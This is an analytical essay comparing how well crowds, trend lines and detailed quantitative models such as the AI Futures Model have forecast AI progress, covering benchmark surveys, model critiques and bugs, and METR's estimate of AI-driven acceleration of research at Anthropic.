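Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, which simple rules predict well, so we can't conclude that a trend line would have beaten the forecasters on the AI questions alone.

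The participants also did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times the amount of carbon dioxide actually captured from the air.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their answers after ChatGPT came out. Six milestones had come before the median predicted date, and six had come after it or were overdue. The only outcome outside the researchers' 90% ranges was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

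Grace asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. An AI had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median date for that milestone was 2027.

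Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. He cites Platt's Law, a half-serious observation that forecasts of human-level AI are always about 30 years away. The typical date researchers gave in 2022 was three years later than the one given in 2016. It would have been the same if they had kept to the earlier dates, and six years later if they had kept to the same number of years away. Most of the respondents in 2022 were new, so the shift reflects a habit of the profession more than of particular people. This habit also makes the success of the 2016 survey look partly lucky.

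Researchers revised their forecasts sharply after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most successful crowd was the 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows this comparison, along with simple trend forecasts where the data allow them.

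| Quantity | Value given in survey | Median forecast | Simple trend | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
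| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $25bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.45% | 0.625% |

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published the trend forecasts for RE-Bench, SWE-bench and Cybench in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a month after the survey closed. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, then an S-shaped curve linking those ratings to benchmark scores. In tests on earlier benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

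The crowd and the trend were about equally accurate on SWE-bench and Cybench, but the crowd was far more accurate on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench trend was based on METR's scores for eight models, and METR had not tried hard to get the best performance out of them. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method left out gains from reasoning models. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, during the survey, and respondents could take that into account. RE-Bench is a good example of what judgement can add, although its final score covers only five of the seven tasks.

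The revenue trend was calculated after the event from figures that the survey gave its respondents. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion in eight months, and at that pace it would reach $18.2 billion 16 months later. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold in 15 months and would reach $6.3 billion after another 12, for a combined total of about $25 billion. However, someone who added the companies together first and treated OpenAI's August figure as a December one would have got only $13 billion. Many respondents who explained their forecasts assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

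For public concern, the simple forecast in the table is no change, and it was much closer than the crowd's.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, and the combined median fell between the two. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had made the same jump along an S-shaped curve from 45%, their median would have been about 71%, almost halving the error.

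Respondents could also give 80% ranges. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, very close to the 80% target. On revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time. But fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

These respondents were also atypical forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its followers on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most forecasters would have called that view extreme, yet the respondents still underestimated revenue by almost half.

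### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a broader group of over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A sample of the public answers the same questions.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025, even though they answered more than six months before Todd. The choice of forecasters made more difference here than any method of averaging their forecasts could have.

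The panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A commenter on that article pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The panel was therefore off by about three problems, but it had expected that gain to take five years.

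We can compare the panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon with a trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of 216 days, close to the 212 days METR had published a year earlier. By the time of the survey, METR's newer estimates of the doubling time ranged from 196 days for the whole series to 89 days for models since 2024. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace as the 50% horizon, those rates give 3.7 and 10.9 hours by the end of the year, both above the experts' median. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours.

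The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. At a 216-day doubling time, the horizon would rise from 3.4 hours to eight by about September 2027. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the same survey expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they had not compared the two answers. The superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to what their short-range forecast implied, and the public said 2037.

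When Todd compared the groups' forecasts with what happened, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that things the leaders expected within six months have tended to take six to 18 months. This ranking covers one 18-month period in which progress was unusually fast. Anyone who habitually gives early dates would look good in such a period, even without any particular insight. Although Todd had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, he says he also underestimated progress.

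### Famous problems in mathematics

Crowds made their largest error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years, as Platt's Law would suggest, but waited less than two.

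LEAP's experts expected AI to help solve a Millennium problem sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. At a constant rate over 15 years, that is only about 6% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to find something new.

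Even very good forecasters have been surprised by AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that within months she decided this forecast had failed, though when she checked, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

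### Why the crowds were too slow

Todd blames part of his error on thinking about benchmark scores in equal steps. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much extra capability as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will predict 12% after another two years, but if capability keeps rising at the same pace, the score will be 42%. The revenue forecasts had a related problem, because even people who thought in multiples chose ones that were too small.

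Slow updating explains other errors. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast matched a growth rate that METR had already revised. Their broader views also changed slowly. Experts who answered both the summer 2025 and spring 2026 surveys raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Such a small change could be reasonable if they had already expected most of the progress, but their benchmark forecasts suggest they had not. People can also update too much, as the respondents who saw o3's FrontierMath score did.

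Averaging can't remove errors like these if most forecasters make them in the same direction. On the benchmarks that Todd scored, most of the LEAP panel was on the same side of the outcome, even though the experts disagreed with one another. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. Adding people doesn't seem to help much either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the number of forecasters on a question, which ranged from about 25 to 100, had no detectable effect on accuracy. Metaculus also gives more weight to people with better records, but that did not solve the problem.

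### Questions on which crowds were right or too optimistic

Overall, the errors in the Metaculus forecasts roughly balanced. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their overestimates were usually large. Prieto doubts that all these questions measured AI progress, since one set concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

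Judging crowds by their benchmark forecasts may make them seem to underestimate AI progress. People who write forecasting questions tend to pick tests on which AI does badly but might soon improve. A score of 2% has little room to fall, so most surprises will be upwards. Developers also train their models to do well on prominent tests. A broader set of questions about AI in the workplace might show smaller errors, or overestimates.

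The AI Digest respondents expected public concern about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by about 40%. Some of them had expected job losses or safety fears to alarm people within the year. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. But crowds have also underestimated how much people use AI. Most LEAP panellists expected people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

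The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

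None of these exercises covers more than a few years, and accuracy over a few years has so far been a poor guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such machines are decades away. Their disagreement is largely about how well benchmark scores reflect AI's ability to replace people.

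## Do the newer detailed models add anything to simpler versions?

Forecasters can't use benchmark scores to settle when AI will replace researchers, because they disagree about how those scores translate into useful work. The AI Futures Model tries to represent that step with 33 parameters. Forecasters have since modelled much the same process with eight parameters and with three, using much of the same evidence. Comparing these models is the closest thing to a test of what added complexity does. None of their dates can be checked yet, so the comparison can show how much the extra parameters change the forecasts but not whether they improve accuracy.

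### Eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, spent about 15 hours on a smaller version of the AI Futures Model, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations. The first gives the speed at which algorithms improve, with ^ marking a power:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ is its rate of increase. L is the amount of human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing L by 1 − f accounts for people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people.

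The second equation gives the fraction of tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

Effective compute is C × S, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the S-shaped curve that METR and Epoch AI also use. The number v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Better algorithms raise f, which speeds up research, which improves algorithms further.

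Kwa calls his parameter ranges "basically educated guesses". He assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks. In his model, raising that share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold a year soon after. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, although he later gives mid-2032 in the same note.

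We can check how much the feedback matters by removing it. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the equations predict 99% automation in early 2033. If we hold f at its starting value in the first equation, so that automation no longer speeds up research, the date moves to late 2033. An even cruder method drops the first equation and assumes algorithms keep improving fivefold a year. Effective compute then has to grow about two-million-fold to take AI from 37.5% of tasks to 99%, which happens around the end of 2031.

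The three calculations differ by about two years, but moving v from one end of Kwa's range to the other shifts the date in the crudest version by six years, from the start of 2029 to the start of 2035. The feedback is weak because α is only about 0.2 at the middle of his ranges, so a hundred times as much labour makes research only 2.6 times as fast. Kwa also made the deliberately cautious assumptions that AI never automates everything and never develops the superhuman research taste that drives the fastest simulations in the AI Futures Model.

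Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible. AI did very little AI research before 2025, and its effect on research is the main thing he is modelling. So past data can't be used to test the part of the model that makes it different from a trend line with a threshold. He also concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he based this conclusion on variations of the AI Futures Model, which share many assumptions.

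### Three parameters

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's simplest model extends the growth of coding uplift. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift when an Automated Coder (AC) arrives and d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, then

time until AC = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

With Kokotajlo's medians of 2, 20 and five months, an AC was 4.25 doublings away in August 2026, or about 21 months.

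The evidence for the doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their average estimate of the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth came from an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. This table shows how the date changes when we change one input at a time.

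| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC at an uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |

The threshold of 32 is the full model's median, which Kokotajlo thought was slightly too high. The last two rows use the top of METR's measured range and the average from Anthropic's survey. Their dates are 20 months apart, so measuring today's uplift properly may be the best way to improve this forecast.

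Kokotajlo's date in the full model was about December 2027, five months earlier than in the three-parameter version. This is partly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development, and partly because the doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation of coding. Together, the extra parts moved the date by about as much as shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 months.

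The small model is also easier to test. It predicts an uplift of about 6 in August 2027 with a five-month doubling time, and about 12 with 3.5 months. The five-month version, run backwards from an uplift of 2, implies 1.4 in February 2026, when METR published its estimate of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low, so the gap is only a mild warning. But the small model can't give a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) or estimate the effect of a limit on computing power. Answering those questions is a better reason to build the full model than estimating the date of AC.

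### The parameter that moves the date by 21 years

In the original AI Futures Model, the AC date depended on how quickly time horizons would grow. One parameter set how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon took compared with the one before. At 1, every doubling took the same amount and growth was exponential, while below 1 each doubling took less than the last. METR reports that changing this parameter could move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049.

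Suppose the time horizon is one hour and an AC needs a horizon of 125 working years, about 18 doublings away. Those doublings take seven and a half years at five months each, but only four years if the first takes five months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before. The difference grows if effective compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, because the later doublings take longer in calendar time.

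Data can't yet determine this parameter, so Lifland estimated it from his own experience of coding. He judged how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, which implied about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. At 0.7, with a first doubling of five months, the horizon would become infinite in 17 months. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that he settled on a median of 0.92 partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

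Kwa avoided the problem by leaving out time horizons, and by August 2026 the AI Futures Project was also giving most weight to uplift. This makes sense because it is easier to say how much uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have. But removing a disputed parameter can make a forecast look more certain without any new evidence. Nobody has measured uplift well either, and Kwa has said his overall view is less certain than his model's output.

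### A curve that ignores its starting point

The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, had found a related problem in June 2025. The earlier model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve that started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

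4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Lifland thought a superhuman coder, the milestone in that model, needed a horizon of ten years. The curve reaches ten years in 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and takes only eight months longer if it starts at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years.

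The AI Futures Project accepted the arithmetic but replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In its view, the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so the whole curve should shift to the right. That is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it also shows that the published simulation handled ordinary errors badly. If the true horizon were half the measured one, shifting the curve would delay every later date by five months, while the published method would delay the ten-year horizon by less than one month.

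titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Since three parameters were already too many for the data to choose between them, titotal argued against using six, nine or 14, and wrote that "more complicated does not equal better". The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It defended its choice mainly with METR's argument about infinite horizons, and added that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes carry over from one long task to another. Neither argument says when growth will speed up.

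When run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the modellers had estimated that AI was adding only 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up between its current value, 1.1, and its value for a superhuman coder, 8.5. At the halfway point, the code used 3.06 when Lifland had intended 1.87. His intended method interpolated the speed-up minus 1, much as the three-parameter model now does with uplift.

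According to the AI Futures Project, fixing the bug alone moved the median nine months later. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the modellers' own corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The modellers say they would have found the bug if they had run the model backwards before publication. Simple models can have bugs too, but bugs are easier to miss in a model with more parts.

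The modellers defended the model's complexity by saying that they would otherwise have to adjust for the same factors by intuition, and that including them in the model is more transparent. That is true, and titotal could find the bug only because the code was public. But the same factor can affect a forecast much more as a compounding equation than as an intuitive adjustment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that further improvements, mostly to the treatment of automated research, moved the median for full automation of coding by three to five years. The extra parts of the model changed Kokotajlo's date by far less in August 2026.

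### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's main worry was that people were making life decisions because of a weak model that looked rigorous. He recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AGI has in effect assumed that it is far away. It also argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", with "vibes" meaning intuition.

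*The practical value of flawed models*, an essay by a reader who agreed with most of titotal's technical points, argues that doing nothing is also a bet, and that preparing too early for AGI may do less harm than preparing too late. A student who leaves university to work on AI safety will probably be fine if AGI takes decades. For governments, however, the best plan for AGI in three years may be a poor one for AGI in 30, and there may be no plan that works well for both. The essay acknowledges that a false alarm could also damage policymakers' credibility.

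These are good arguments for taking early dates seriously, but not for preferring a detailed model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school needs a rough probability that AGI will arrive in the next decade, and a trend line with wide error bars can provide one. The AI Futures Project compares modelling with intuition, but a simple model is also an alternative to intuition.

### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

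The *AI 2027* scenario made many predictions that people can already check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025 the measured quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July and, with Halstead, to 70–90% in August.

These percentages depend on how the modellers combine the predictions. In the February grading, averages over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The August figure also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of those was far too high, since the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified and the best result was 74.5%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions.

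The scenario shows no clear advantage over trend lines on the quantities where we can compare them. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Extending the company's 2024 growth gives $18.2 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but METR's 104-day trend line also predicted the later horizons well. The graph that the AI Futures Project had publicised contained a separate bug and was less accurate, as the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace it showed.

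If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year of rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The detailed model accounted for a slowdown that the simple ratio left out, but that slowdown is itself a forecast.

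### Lifland's corrections to his own model

Lifland has repeatedly made his forecast later than his model's output, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes, and he thinks he was right to do so with the *AI 2027* model. He did it again in December 2025, moving the forecast for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th-percentile year from 2062 to 2085.

The December correction looks worse so far. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's forecast had moved earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's, which had moved by more than a year. By August, Lifland's median was January 2030, closer to the model's original output than to his corrected forecast. This doesn't prove that the correction was wrong, because his later opinion isn't an outcome. But it shows that a general allowance for unknown mistakes can move a forecast in the wrong direction, since those mistakes can make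 it too late as well as too early.

### Three methods that share one simulation

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using three methods to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. The first extends time horizons to a guessed threshold, the second uses the level and growth of coding uplift, and the third extends the revenue of the leading AI company. For the third, the modellers guess how much revenue a company would have when it achieves an AC, and they relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, but they expect this growth to slow.

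Each forecaster weights the three methods by judgement, and the model combines the results into one distribution using a linear pool, which would keep any disagreement between the methods as extra uncertainty. The modellers can't estimate the weights from past results because no AC has arrived. Research on combining forecasts suggests equal weights in such cases, but the choice hardly matters here because all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident.

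The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. They differ only in how they set the effective compute that an AC needs. All three then use the same simulation, with the same forecasts of computing power and staff and the same equations for automated research. The same person also chooses the inputs for all three, knowing roughly when he expects an AC. The modellers tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

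If each method had a typical error of two years and the errors were independent, the average of the three would have a typical error of 14 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would have a typical error of 22 months, but the standard deviation among the three dates would be only about 11 months. So the dates could be close together even if their average was almost as inaccurate as any one of them.

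Replacing one forecaster's inputs with another's changed the forecast date much more than replacing the full model with a three-parameter formula did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives median dates for AC of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, even though all three used the same model. Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland was that confident only by October 2070.

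The agreement between methods also did not protect against an error in the simulation they shared. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred an AI-driven speed-up from METR's estimates. They reported that even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

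## Which forecasts foresaw AI speeding up AI research?

The main reason to prefer a detailed model is that it can include AI speeding up AI research, which a line through past results leaves out. Until late 2026, people outside the leading companies had little evidence of how large this effect was. In November, METR published an estimate for Anthropic that was higher than most outside forecasters had expected.

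### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

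Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's evaluators write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could share their broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers of the full version might also disagree about it.

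METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

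When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 may be more accurate for Anthropic.

METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders can check the speed-up much better than its cause.

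Anthropic had already estimated a similar speed-up. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

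### Did both kinds of forecast fail?

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Taking 80% of the increase in the AECI estimate gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Under Kokotajlo's August distribution, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance.

A constant-rate trend assumes no speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new AECI trend at 29 points a year, so METR's ratio implies about 15 points a year before that. A forecaster who extended the old line from October 2025 would have been about 14 points too low a year later, which is almost a year of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI also found a pace of 15 points a year on its own index after progress sped up in April 2024, so even a forecaster who had switched to that steeper line would have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

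The trend line looks better on public data alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the scores of unreleased models. METR's 104-day trend in time horizons had also held up until May 2026.

If METR's central estimate is right, both the simple trend and the detailed model were wrong, but the detailed model's error is more informative. The trend's error shows only that the pace changed. Lifland and colleagues had published probabilities for the speed-up itself, so anyone can score their forecast, and they could look for the part of the model that caused the error. They have tried changing both the parameters and the equations but have not reached a firm conclusion.

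The model's history gives some reason to doubt that more careful modelling makes forecasts more accurate. The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 put a speed-up of this size in about April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* then gave much later dates for automated coding, in significant part because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Some of their changes corrected real mistakes, but the scenario's forecast of the speed-up was more accurate than the later model's, even though the scenario was too fast on most of the other measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded.

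Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, may also have underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 is correct and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. His forecast was therefore either badly wrong or roughly right, depending on which of METR's analyses we use.

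METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to pool forecasters' judgements, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029 and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, because the speed-up in the question is larger and the deadline is later.

Forecasters had some warning that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated in July that this implied an uplift of more than 2x for researchers in every economic model he tried, if the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed. Greenblatt had thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast (*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees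 4x more productive*, Redwood Research). Anthropic's staff had the best access to the evidence, and their own reports came closest to METR's later estimate. It was still reasonable to distrust those reports at the time, because METR's earlier attempt to measure uplift had given far lower figures.

### How filtering produced a date of February 2027

Lifland and colleagues did not rebuild their model after METR's report. They kept the equations and the August ranges for the parameters, then filtered the results:

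1. Draw a value for each parameter at random from its range.
2. Run the simulation and record both the speed-up from AI in November 2026 and the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
3. Repeat this many times, and discard every run whose November speed-up doesn't match METR's estimate.
4. Take the median SAR date of the runs that remain.

The answer was February 2027, only three months after they published it. Kokotajlo's median in August had been about the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the dates later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the extra speed grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. That is very fast, but in most runs that met only the first condition, it grew even faster.

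Filtering assumes that the equations are right and only the parameters were unusual. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's ranges would reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. If something the model leaves out caused the speed-up, the surviving runs match it for the wrong reason, and their later dates could be badly wrong. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste had reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, although METR tested public models and Anthropic's internal ones may be better.

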